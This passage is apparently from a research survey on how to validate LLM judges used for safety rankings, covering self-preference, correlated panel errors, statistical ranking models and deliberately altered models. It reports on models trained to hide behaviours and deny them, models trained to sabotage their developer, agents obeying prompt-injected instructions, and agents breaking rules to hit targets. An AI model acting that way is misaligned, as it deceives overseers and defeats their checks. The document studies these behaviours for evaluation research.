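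A judge may prefer its own responses because they are better, so researchers need to account for quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) did this with expert human ratings of more than 5,000 responses. It found that some of its nine judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still gave higher scores to their own responses and to those of related models.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a simple measure of a judge's bias can go wrong. The study tested four families of open models, using one size of model to write responses and another to judge them, so that no judge assessed its own writing. The simple measure compares how often a judge picks its own family's responses with how often it picks those of the other families. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased, because it chose Qwen's responses in 62.0% of comparisons and the other families'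 in 46.0% on average. The Yi judge looked neutral, at 49.7% for its own family and 50.1% for the others.

But Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so Awuni and colleagues compared how often different judges chose the same family. The other three judges chose Qwen 54.4% of the time and Yi 42.1% of the time, in each case 7.6 points less often than the family's own judge did. Across all four families, this difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Accounting for human preferences, where two annotators had agreed on them, did not reduce the effect.

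Hiding the models' names would not remove this preference, because the judges in these studies respond to the text itself. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token (a word or part of a word) in their own family's responses about twice the probability, on average, that they gave tokens in other families' responses. When they accounted for this difference, the measured preference shrank by 61%. They describe this as an association and do not claim that familiarity causes the preference.

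How strongly judges favor their own answers is disputed. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because it is a poor judge of that question. They compared how often judges choose their own wrong answers with how often they choose other models' wrong answers, and only 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges only slightly preferred stories by their own model family.

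Even if Roytburg and colleagues' explanation accounts for much of the effect, a judge could still rank its own model too high. The judge is least reliable on questions it can't answer, which are the ones its own model gets wrong. Another model may fail on questions the judge understands, and the judge will catch those errors. The same thing could happen in safety testing if a model does not recognise a certain kind of medical advice as dangerous. It would give that advice when tested and pass it when judging.

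A tester cannot count on a more capable judge to avoid self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 20 models, greater capability did not bring less of this bias.

A judge from an unrelated company may also be biased. Han and Kim compared each judge's scores for every company's models with the voters' scores. Three of the five judges favoured their own company's models, and the Claude Opus 5.5 judge ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, while the voters ranked it seventh. Haiku, however, marked down models from its own company, Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models but scored Anthropic's models 24.5 points higher than the voters did.

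If a judge with a family preference becomes the reference, judges that share the preference gain measured accuracy and unbiased judges lose it. The studies of family preference mostly concern quality or correctness. They are a reason to check for similar preferences in safety verdicts, but they don't estimate how large those would be.

### When automatic metrics outranked people

A judge can agree with a human reference better than other humans do and still not be fit to replace it. In machine translation, some automatic metrics already agree that well. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) used seven sets of translations from 2020 to 2024, each rated by several groups of people. It treated one group's ratings as the ground truth and scored the other groups and the automatic metrics against them.

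Experienced annotators produced the ground truth using MQM, a method in which they mark every error in a translation and its severity. The other groups used either MQM or simpler rating methods. Proietti and colleagues made sure nobody belonged to two groups, because people agreeing with their own ratings would have inflated the human scores. The table gives the soft pairwise accuracy for ranking whole translation systems.

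| Translations | Human groups | A leading automatic metric |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2020 | 84.6% to 96.5% | BLEURT-0.2: 86.8% |
| Chinese–English, 2020 | 79.2% to 92.1% | BLEURT-0.2: 72.6% |
| English–German, 2022 | 66.6% to 94.5% | MetricX-23-QE-XXL: 94.9% |
| English–Chinese, 2022 | 80.8% to 87.2% | MetricX-23-XXL: 87.7% |
| English–German, 2023 | 88.9% to 93.5% | GEMBA-MQM: 94.5% |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 86.3% to 95.5% | GEMBA-MQM: 93.2% |
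| English–Spanish, 2024 | 80.1% (one group) | CometKiwi-XXL: 86.1% |

The best human group scored highest on both sets from 2020. On four of the five later sets, a metric scored higher than every human group, although only the English–Spanish lead over the best group was statistically significant. Metrics did even better at ranking individual translations, but Proietti and colleagues warn that the measure used there favours finely graded scores over whole numbers given by people.

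One reading is that the metrics now judge translations as well as people do. The overall findings held when Proietti and colleagues used different human groups as the ground truth, which supports this reading.

The metrics may also have learned the habits of MQM annotators. Proietti and colleagues mention an earlier metric that its developers tuned to match the annotators behind the ground truth, and it reached exceptionally high agreement with them. Under the formula for shared errors, such a metric could rank above better human raters because it would share the annotators' mistakes, while a separate group of people would make different ones.

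The tests may also have been too easy or the ratings too poor. On the English–Spanish set, a metric that assesses only fluency did as well as the human group. Such a metric cannot detect a fluent mistranslation, so the systems may have differed mainly in small points of style. The 2023 English–German set had only 145 source passages, and most of its human groups did not score statistically significantly better than some metrics that only compare surface wording.

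Proietti and colleagues conclude that it is too early to claim human parity. They cannot settle this with their design, because their ground truth comes from one of the groups whose reliability is in question. Tencent's translation judge also matched an expert-revised standard slightly more often than the average annotator did. This makes the first reading more plausible for translation, although Tencent was testing its own product.

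A safety judge could outrank human labellers by detecting something other than harm. For example, if all the harmful responses in a test have the same blunt tone, a judge that detects the tone will do well.

### Picking a winner from many judges

The more judges a tester tries, the more likely she is to find one that scores well by luck. A judge that guesses the order of six models has a 1 in 36 chance of getting at least 13 of the 15 pairs right, so the chance that at least one of 20 independent guessers does so is

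1 − (35/36)^20 = 43%

With 48 guessers, the chance is 74%. The best of 20 guessers scores 82% on average, although any guesser would average 50% on new groups of models.

Luck can also determine which of several good judges ranks best. Suppose 20 judges are equally good, and each would average 80% over many groups of six models. Assume, as a simplification, that each additional wrong pair multiplies the probability of a particular order by 0.45, and that the judges err independently. The chance that at least one judge gets all 15 pairs right is then about 79%. The tester would probably choose a judge with a perfect score, but that judge's expected score on the next group would still be 80%.

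Testing judges on more target models makes it much easier to rule out luck as the explanation for a high score. In Gera and colleagues' comparison of 48 judges on 63 target models, the winner scored more than nine standard deviations above the average for random guessing, which is too high to be explained by luck. Luck may still have affected which of the leading judges came first.

If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, trying 20 of them gives fewer than 20 independent chances of a lucky score. The tester then has less reason to worry about luck and more reason to worry about shared errors.

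### Using the winner on new models

A judge that ranks one group of models well may do worse on the next. New models may write in a different style, or fail in ways that did not appear in the original test. Developers may also have used the judge's scores to train them.

Adding even a few new models creates many untested pairs. Nine models make 36 pairs, and adding three more creates 30 new ones, so 45% of the pairs in the combined ranking include at least one model the judge hasn't been checked on. If the judge ranks 34 of the old pairs correctly but only 18 of the new ones, its overall accuracy falls from 94% to 79%.

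Flash-Lite, one of Han and Kim's best judges, scored Google's models 15.5 points higher than the voters did, OpenAI's 12.5 points higher and Anthropic's 11.0 points lower. Haiku, another of the best, followed the same pattern. The voters had put two Google models and two OpenAI models in the top four places and three Anthropic models in the bottom three, so these tendencies pushed the judges' rankings towards the human one. If an Anthropic model led another group of models, the same tendencies would push it down the judges' rankings.

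The judges may instead just be exaggerating gaps that the voters also see. This explanation is more favourable, because that habit could transfer to new models without doing any harm. The results for the nine models fit both explanations, since the judges favoured models from the same companies that the voters did. A better test would use a group in which the companies' models were more evenly mixed in the voters' ranking.

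### When a strong judge can serve as the reference

A judge can still be a useful provisional reference because it can apply the same instructions to thousands of responses and is sometimes less noisy than individual people. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the voters' preference reliably on 22 of Han and Kim's 23 clearly separated pairs. Eight of those pairs required samples of at least 50 human votes.

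A judge's score can differ from its true accuracy by no more than the reference's error rate, so a more accurate reference makes the scores more reliable. If the reference is right on 97% of pairs, no judge's score can be off by more than 3 points, so a judge that leads another by more than 6 points must be more accurate on those models. If the reference is right on only 85%, the lead must exceed 30 points. A strong automated reference can therefore eliminate poor judges, but it can't be relied on to choose between good ones. The tester also needs independent evidence that the reference is 97% accurate.

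Held-out models provide part of that evidence. They reduce the risk of choosing a judge that ranked the original models well by chance. If they are newer than the models used to choose the judge, they also test whether its accuracy transfers. For AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. The resulting ranking correlated with the ranking from live votes at above 0.98. AutoEval picked the better model in over 90% of pairs more than 10 points apart on Arena's scale, and in all pairs more than 15 points apart. Human votes could not reliably separate models within 5 points of each other.

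This is good evidence that AutoEval can predict users' preferences for a few months' worth of new models. The test works because Arena compared AutoEval's predictions with new human votes. If Arena had used another judge's ranking instead, holding out models would not have removed the errors the two judges share.

Human labels on disputed pairs resolve the circularity. When a new judge and the reference judge disagree about which of two models is safer, only one of them can be right, so people can label responses from both models to settle the dispute. In the earlier example, the 95% judge disagreed with the 85% reference on 18.5% of all pairs. This comprised 14.25% where the new judge was right and 4.25% where the reference was right. The new judge would therefore win 77% of the disputes, even though it scored only 81.5% against the reference. Close pairs may need more labels than the tester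 can collect, and she should leave those unresolved rather than assume the reference is right.

Checking only the pairs on which the judges disagree would miss any errors they share. To find shared errors, the tester also needs labels for randomly chosen pairs on which the judges agree. The labelled responses must include some that both judges passed as safe, unlike the labelled set in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The labellers also need the right expertise, or they may overlook the same harms as the judges.

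Using a reference judge that is unrelated to the target models guards against own-family preference, but it can exclude much of the data when the main developers supply both the judges and the targets. In Han and Kim's study, leaving out battles that involved a judge's own company would have removed between 31% and 63% of the data. An unrelated judge may still favour another company's models, as Luna did, so the tester should check its verdicts against human labels separately for each model family.

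Finally, the reference has to be replaceable. Arena labels AutoEval scores as such and updates them once enough people have voted, which limits how long an error can last. A safety team has no comparable supply of free human judgements, so it has to budget for new labels whenever it adds important models. It can also decide in advance how many disagreements with the old judge a new one must get right to replace it. If it replaces the reference, it has to recalculate the other judges' scores, because some of them may have ranked highly only because they made the same mistakes as the old reference.

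## Reference orderings from panels, statistical models and altered models

A tester who cannot pay for human labels on every new model can instead score her judges against a reference ordering that relies on an assumption. She could get this ordering by having several judges vote, or by fitting a statistical model that estimates the judges' reliability and the target models' safety together. She could also deliberately make a less safe copy of a model, so that she knows the correct order of the two before any judge sees them.

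### When a second judge agrees

The smallest panel has two judges. A tester ranks some models with one judge, repeats the comparison with a judge from another company, and trusts the conclusions they share. Han and Kim studied how much the second judge helps.

Han and Kim started from 135,634 Chatbot Arena battles and kept those in which a user had asked a single question and picked one of the two responses. They sampled nine systems with many battles, and 33 of the 36 possible pairs had enough battles to include. They fixed the prompt, the hypotheses and the analysis code before collecting the verdicts they report. All five judges then saw the 4,000 battles without the systems' names.

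The voters had a statistically clear preference on 23 of the pairs. The last column of the table shows for how many of those pairs the judge also had a clear preference, and how often that preference matched the voters'.

| Judge | Tau with the voters' ranking | Pairs in the voters' order | Clear preferences that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 34 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 34 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
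| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 21 of 36 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.78 | 32 of 36 | 20 of 21 |

Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8 but got 0.67. The majority vote did worse than either of the two best judges alone.

They tested second opinions on the three cheap judges from different companies, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. A single judge's clear preferences matched the voters' 80% of the time on average, and preferences that two judges shared matched 90% of the time. The whole gain came from combining Luna with another judge. Haiku and Flash-Lite each made only one mistake on the 23 pairs, and it was the same one, so combining them didn't help. Combining Luna with either of them removed most of Luna's mistakes, and seven of the eight remaining preferences were right. But it left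 15 of the 23 pairs with no conclusion, so coverage was 35%.

A tester without human votes can see that two judges agree, but she can't tell whether the second has filtered out the mistakes of a bad first judge or repeated those of a good one. Han and Kim therefore recommend using a second judge to catch an unreliable first one, and warn against using it in place of human validation. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help much either. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna failed to reproduce the voters' preference reliably on 16 of the 23 pairs, Opus on 8 and Sonnet on 6.

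The result depends heavily on one poor judge, Luna, which may have performed poorly because Han and Kim ran it with its reasoning switched off. They also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, citing logistical reasons.

For safety, the bigger limitation is the reference ordering, because Arena voters pick the answer they like. The study also left out votes that both answers were bad, which are the closest thing in the data to a safety verdict. Opus and Sonnet matched the voters less well than Haiku, a smaller model from the same company. One possible explanation, which Han and Kim mention but do not test, is that larger models give more weight to correctness and less to presentation. If so, better judges score lower when they are measured against the voters' ranking.

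### How many votes a panel has

Voting works well when judges make different mistakes, because the majority can then outvote each one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges fall short of this. The calculation needs only the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same items:

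effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent errors divides the variance by k, but averaging k correlated errors divides it only by the number of effective votes.

Kohli tested nine models from seven companies as judges on three sets of 1,000 language inference questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people. On the main set, the correlation between the judges' errors (φ) was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Five judges were worth 1.96, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth 2.6. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

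Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all made up of judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated. Dawid-Skene, a method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, didn't solve it either. It got 70.7% of the main set right, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority.

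The best single judge got 71.8% on the main set, about the same as the panel, and beat the panel on the other two sets by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a tester with no labels wouldn't know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main set, so she would do better on average with the panel than with a judge picked at random.

Other studies disagree about whether a panel can beat its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of online shopping labels, combined 21 judge configurations into a panel that beat every individual judge, although the 21 were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median verdict of several judges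 on seven datasets, and the median did not clearly beat the most accurate single judge on any of them. The median of three language models gave the same wrong answer as another judge, Jev, in 82 of the 83 cases where Jev was confidently wrong.

Models also share errors in safety verdicts. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six open models label 1,483 harmless items, including prompts, responses and descriptions of everyday actions. On average, a single model wrongly flagged 36.4% of them. When a flag required the votes of at least four models, the panel wrongly flagged 21.6%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have wrongly flagged only 8.6%.

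None of these figures directly measures how well a panel ranks models, because even highly correlated errors don't change the order if they raise every model's rate equally. A panel's ranking goes wrong when its members share errors that fall unevenly on the target models. To measure that, a tester would have to apply the formula to the pairs of models that each judge puts in the wrong order, which requires a trusted order for at least some pairs.

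Using a panel as the reference also gives its members an advantage. If three judges each order 80% of pairs correctly and err independently, their majority is right on 89.6% of pairs. A fourth judge, equally accurate and independent, would agree with that majority on 74% of pairs, but each member agrees with it on 84% because its own vote counts toward the majority. A tester who compares judges against a panel should therefore leave the judge she is scoring out of the vote.

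### Seven safety judges with different definitions

Judges may also disagree because they are measuring different things. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) had seven safety judges label about 563,000 responses from 16 target models, and used the majority vote as the label for training a small, fast classifier. Agreement among the judges was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges) of 0.232.

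The judges' disagreement was not random. The StrongREJECT judge and a general Claude judge both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions, and their agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.033). The SORRY-Bench and AILuminate judges ran on models from two different companies and agreed much more (kappa 0.668). In this panel, a judge's instructions mattered at least as much as the company that made its model. This is consistent with what Zhang found by rewording a single judge's prompt.

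A majority vote among such judges is partly a vote about what counts as harm. If four of the seven judges look for a forbidden topic and three look for usable help, the majority will usually follow the forbidden-topic definition. Replacing one judge could change which definition the majority follows, and therefore the order of the target models, even if every judge applies its own instructions perfectly.

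Jeon and colleagues also made a cleaner set of labels by keeping only responses that all the judges called safe or at least five called harmful. This discarded 45% of the data and raised kappa to 0.805. Removing disagreements was bound to raise agreement, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the remaining labels are correct. Discarding contested responses is a reasonable way to build training data, but it is risky when ranking models. Suppose that out of 100 responses each, Ash has 10 that are clearly harmful and 20 contested, while Birch has 12 clearly harmful and 2 contested. After filtering, their rates are 12.5% and 12.2%, but Ash's true rate could be from 10% to 30%, depending on how many of its 20 discarded responses were harmful.

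The labels in that study's final test came from two public benchmarks and described the request, not the response. A refusal to explain how to make a weapon would be labeled "harmful" because the request was harmful. The target models all received the same requests, so under these labels they would all have the same harmful-response rate, apart from a few failed runs, and there would be no reference ordering to compare a judge with.

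### Estimating the judges and the models together

A simple vote counts every judge equally. A statistical model can instead work out from the verdicts alone which judges deserve more weight. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, do this by adding one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry model. Each target model i has a score s(i), each judge k has a sensitivity γ(k), and the probability that judge k prefers model i to model j is

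1 / (1 + exp(−γ(k) × [s(i) − s(j)]))

A judge with a sensitivity of 2 has an 88% chance of preferring a model that is one point better than another. With a sensitivity of 0.1, the chance is 52%, little better than a coin toss. Fitting the statistical model means finding the scores and sensitivities that make the observed verdicts most probable. The more closely a judge's choices follow the common pattern, the higher its sensitivity and the more it influences the scores, so a judge that chooses almost at random has hardly any influence.

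Xu and colleagues found in simulations that when the fit ignored differences between judges, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less than 95% of the time. More data made this worse, because the estimates stayed biased while the intervals shrank. On real data, weighting the judges brought the ranking closer to human preferences.

The verdicts alone do not show which end of the ranking is the safer one. If Ash has a score of 1, Birch a score of 0 and a judge a sensitivity of 2, the judge prefers Ash 88% of the time. If Ash's score is instead −1 and the judge's sensitivity is −2, the minus signs cancel and the judge still prefers Ash 88% of the time. Reversing the sign of every score and every sensitivity leaves all the predicted verdicts unchanged. The same verdicts therefore fit both a case where Ash is safer and the judges respond to safety, and a case where Birch is safer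 and the judges respond to something that tends to go with being unsafe, such as answering confidently.

Xu and colleagues rule out the second version by requiring every sensitivity to be positive. This is usually sensible, but it assumes that the judges, on the whole, tend to rank better models higher. Phi-4 did the opposite when it marked obscure factual questions, putting about three-quarters of model pairs in the wrong order. If most of a panel did so for the same reason, the fitted ranking would be reversed and the worst judges could get the highest sensitivities. Xu and colleagues say that sensitivity is "not a measure of objective correctness".

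A panel can also produce the wrong order when none of its judges generally prefers worse responses. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding expert and two general judges comparing a correct but terse response with a polished one that contains a subtle fatal bug. The expert prefers the correct response 62% of the time, but each general judge prefers it only 15% of the time. If the three judges give equal numbers of verdicts, the correct response wins 31% of comparisons, and more verdicts only make the wrong order look more certain. Giving each judge a single sensitivity doesn't fix this, because the three judges respond equally strongly to the ranking they share.

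As a remedy, Yu and colleagues estimate a consensus ranking and, separately, how particular judges depart from it. Their method would show that the expert disagrees, but the consensus would still favour the response with the bug, so someone has to know that the first judge is the expert. The same would be true of a pharmacist on a panel judging medical answers.

### Letting the models judge each other

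*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses the target models themselves as judges. Each model compares other models' answers to everyday questions and judges which better fits a written list of values, called a constitution, such as one describing universal kindness. The method uses these comparisons to calculate how likely each judge would be to pick each model's answer as the best. Each model's score is the average support it receives, with support from high-scoring models counting for more.

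A set of scores satisfies this rule, even though it sounds circular. Chang and colleagues describe the scoring as a rotating office. The model in office judges the next round and hands the office to the model whose answer it rates highest. A model's score is the share of time it spends in office.

The premise is that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution better is also a better judge of whether others' behaviour fits. An invented example with three models shows what can happen if this is false. Ash and Birch each pick their own answer 50% of the time, the other's 40% and Cedar's 10%. Cedar picks its own answer 60% of the time and each of the others' 20%. A plain average of the three judges gives Cedar 27% of the support. The weighted version gives it 20%, because Cedar's low score reduces the weight of its own verdicts. If Ash and Birch both miss dangerous medical advice that Cedar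 detects, the weighting has reduced the influence of the only judge that detects it.

Chang and colleagues propose the method for subjective traits on which reasonable judges may differ, and for average behaviour rather than rare catastrophic failures. A consensus is a sensible target for kindness but a much weaker stand-in for the share of dangerous requests that a model helps with.

### Two opposite orderings from the same verdicts

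The sign reversal in Xu and colleagues' model is easy to rule out if we assume the judges are mostly competent. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that how much such an assumption can establish depends on how many grades the judge can give.

With two grades, such as harmful and harmless, a judge keeps the models in order if it errs in the same way on every target model and flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. Vossler and colleagues also show that the order can be recovered when each judge treats only its own responses differently, provided there are at least two judges and four target models.

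The same assumptions are not enough with three or more grades. Suppose a judge grades 100 responses from each of two models as safe, minor failures or severe failures, and the tester gives a model one harm point for each minor failure and two for each severe one. The table shows two explanations of the judge's verdicts.

| | Ash: safe / minor / severe | Birch: safe / minor / severe | Harm points, Ash | Harm points, Birch | Safer model |
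|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts | 70 / 28 / 2 | 78 / 14 / 8 | 32 | 30 | Birch |
| True grades if the judge makes no errors | 70 / 28 / 2 | 78 / 14 / 8 | 32 | 30 | Birch |
| True grades if the judge calls half of all severe failures minor | 70 / 26 / 4 | 78 / 6 / 16 | 34 | 38 | Ash |

Both explanations fit the verdicts exactly. In both, the judge treats the two models alike and never gives a worse grade to a better response. A million more responses would make the percentages in the first row more precise but would not rule out either explanation. The five-point severity scale that Gautam and colleagues average into a model score can have the same problem.

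If the tester counts every failure equally, Birch is safer under either explanation, with 22 failures to Ash's 30. But she is then ranking the models by a different property, one that ignores how severe each failure is.

A few human labels would show which explanation is true. Under the second explanation, 8 of the 14 Birch responses that the judge called minor are really severe, while under the first none are. If the second explanation were true and someone read ten responses drawn from a large supply of Birch's "minor" failures, the chance of finding no severe ones would be about 1 in 5,000. So although verdicts alone can't determine the order, a tester who knows which responses to check may need only a few human labels to get the missing information.

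When labels are unavailable, Vossler and colleagues suggest expressing assumptions about the judge as probabilities and recalculating the ranking under different assumptions. If two models keep the same order under every plausible assumption, that order is fairly safe to report. On several benchmarks, this method ranked models more accurately than treating the judges' scores as correct, and its uncertainty ranges contained the true values considerably more often.

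Disagreement between judges can set a limit on their accuracy without any labels. If there is a right order, two judges that disagree on 6 of 15 pairs make at least six errors between them, so they can't both have more than 12 pairs right. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, turns this reasoning into an alarm. In one example, two graders compared 25 pairs of answers, and the number of times each gave each verdict proved that they could not both be more than 50% accurate on every type of verdict. The alarm doesn't identify which grader is at fault, and it never goes off when judges agree on a wrong answer.

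### Models altered on purpose

A tester can alter a model to get a pair whose safety order she knows without asking any judge. She makes a copy that behaves worse in some chosen way, then checks whether the judge being tested ranks the copy as less safe. Gautam and colleagues also tested their instrument on altered models.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, used altered models to test a tool that measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. In this tool, one model invents scenarios and plays the user, and another judges the conversations. Gupta and colleagues made ten altered versions of Claude by instructing each to show a different quirk, and ran 50 conversations with each version and with the ordinary model. They hid the instructions from the judge and from the model playing the user. The altered version scored clearly higher than the ordinary model for nine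 of the ten quirks.

The exception was self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. The judge had correctly found no difference, and the assumed order was wrong. A tester who hadn't read the transcripts would have counted this as the judge's error. Altering a model therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave differently from the original, so a person or another judge has to check whether it does.

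The test also covers the model that plays the user, as well as the judge. When Gupta and colleagues had GPT-5 play the user, a quirk that makes a model grow steadily more cheerful raised the score by only about 1 point, compared with about 6 points when other models did. The judge was the same throughout, but it can only score behaviour that the conversation brings out.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers a larger collection of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit it when asked. Each model showed its behaviour more often than the original model, Llama 3.3 70B, in an automated check with 50 scenarios per model. Sheshadri and colleagues built the collection to test tools for discovering hidden behaviours, but a tester could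 also use it to check whether a judge ranks each altered model below the original.

Each behaviour comes in four versions, made with different training methods. These versions and the original model form ten pairs, but she would know the order in advance only for the four pairs that include the original. *AuditBench* reports how strongly each version shows its behaviour, but a language model did the scoring, so a ranking of the four versions based on those scores would come from another judge.

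*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has the same limitation. It tested its judge on three altered models from earlier work. The judge rated 6.7%, 17.5% and 29.2% of their responses as misaligned, and none of the unaltered model's. This confirms that the judge correctly ranks the unaltered model above each altered one, but the ranking of the model at 17.5% above the one at 29.2% relies on the judge's ratings alone.

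### Why wide gaps are an easy test

Altered models usually differ a great deal from the originals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent examine five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. The audit identified all three and flagged neither of the benign models, so it ordered all six pairs of a saboteur and a benign model correctly. Any useful audit would have to pass this test, which covered only saboteurs that made no effort to hide.

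A judge with serious faults can pass such a test. The judge that reversed the order of Elm and Fir caught 60% of one model's harmful responses and 95% of the other's. Suppose it catches 95% of the harmful responses from an original model with a true rate of 5%, and 60% of those from an altered copy with a true rate of 60%. It would measure 4.75% for the original and 36% for the copy, and pass easily. It would fail only if it caught less than 8% of the copy's harmful responses. Passing a test with such a wide gap therefore rules out little beyond judges that miss nearly all the harm or mistake harmful responses for safe ones and safe ones for harmful.

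The copy also tends to resemble the original in tone, length and formatting. This reduces confounding from style, but it also hides the errors that most often disturb a ranking of models from different developers. A judge that scores apologies favorably will do so in both versions, and its bias toward its own model family's writing will affect both about equally.

An obvious improvement is to use graded doses, so that the tester has close pairs with a known order. The simplest way would be to mix responses, taking 2% of them from the altered copy in one set, 4% in the next, and so on. This turns out to test much less than it seems to. If the judge's measured rate is m₀ for the original and m₁ for the copy, then a set with a share p of the copy's responses has an expected measured rate of

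m₀ + p(m₁ − m₀)

This rises steadily with p whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. A judge that orders the two endpoints correctly will therefore order all the mixtures correctly, given enough prompts. Testers can use mixtures to find how many prompts they need to detect a small difference, but mixtures can't reveal a bias that the endpoints did not.

Training several copies to different degrees would be a harder test, because the copies could differ in style and in the kind of harm they do. But their order would no longer be certain, because more training on a bad behaviour may not produce more of it in every situation. The tester would then need the human labels she was trying to avoid, to confirm the order of the closest copies.

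Finally, testers can only implant problems they have thought of. If nobody on the team knows that a calm, helpful answer can contain a fatal drug dose, nobody will build a model that gives one, and the team won't find out that the judge misses such answers. Implanted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that emerge by accident, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Even among their own models, detection depended heavily on how they trained the behaviour in. Their automated investigator found the hidden behaviour in 51% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. They recommend testing on many kinds of altered model, since nobody knows which kind most resembles a future model with a problem that nobody implanted.

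## Whether models have a single true safety ordering

Suppose a judge puts every pair of models in the same order as careful human labellers do, on enough responses to rule out luck. The tester then knows which models gave fewer responses that the labellers call harmful, for the requests she sent and under her test conditions. She probably wants to conclude more broadly that one model is safer than another. That conclusion can be wrong, or have no clear meaning, even if neither the judge nor the labellers made a mistake.

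### When each model is safer in one respect

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models working as agents, which use tools and take actions as well as write text. One of the tests, InjecAgent, measures how often an agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in material it reads, an attack called prompt injection. Another, ODCV-Bench, measures how often an agent breaks rules or ethical constraints to meet a performance target. The table gives the failure rates of two of the models, with 95% intervals.

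| | Obeys hidden instructions | Breaks rules to meet a target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42% (29% to 56%) | 16% (10% to 26%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% (0% to 7%) | 45% (35% to 56%) |

Gemini is safer against hidden instructions, and Llama is safer when given a target to meet. The intervals in each column are far apart, so more data would be unlikely to change either result.

Models can be ranked in a partial order, where one model ranks above another if it is at least as safe on every harm and safer on at least one. If each model is safer than the other on some harm, neither ranks above the other. This differs from a tie, because a small improvement in either model would break a tie but would leave these models unranked.

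To get a complete ranking, the tester has to decide how much each harm counts. If hidden instructions get a weight of w and rule-breaking gets the rest, the combined failure rates are

Llama: 0.42w + 0.16(1 − w)

Gemini: 0.45(1 − w)

With equal weights, Llama scores 29% and Gemini 22.5%, so Gemini is safer. If hidden instructions get a quarter of the weight, Llama scores 22.5% and Gemini about 34%, so Llama is safer. The two models score the same when hidden instructions get about 41% of the weight.

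Either choice could be reasonable. A company whose assistant reads email from strangers has good reason to worry about hidden instructions, while broken rules are the greater concern for a company whose agent runs sales campaigns using only internal documents. Each company could weight a test by estimating how often its agent will face that situation and multiplying by the damage a failure would do. Llama fails 42 points more often than Gemini on the hidden-instruction test, and Gemini fails 29 points more often than Llama on the rule-breaking test. Gemini is therefore safer if the weight for hidden instructions is more than 0.69 times the weight for rule-breaking.

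The right weights also depend on how difficult the tests are. Li and colleagues used a harder version of InjecAgent because most models had a rate near zero on the standard one. If a milder attack had halved Llama's rate to 21%, the break-even weight would have risen from 41% to 58%. Readers who are told that a tester weighted both harms equally therefore also need to know how difficult the tests were.

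Conflicts like this become more common as the number of harms grows. If the rankings of models on two harms are unrelated, one model will be safer on both in half of all pairs. With four unrelated harms, one model will be safer on all of them in one pair in eight, and with twelve, the number of hazards in AILuminate, in one pair in 2,048. Real rankings are related, but sometimes only weakly.

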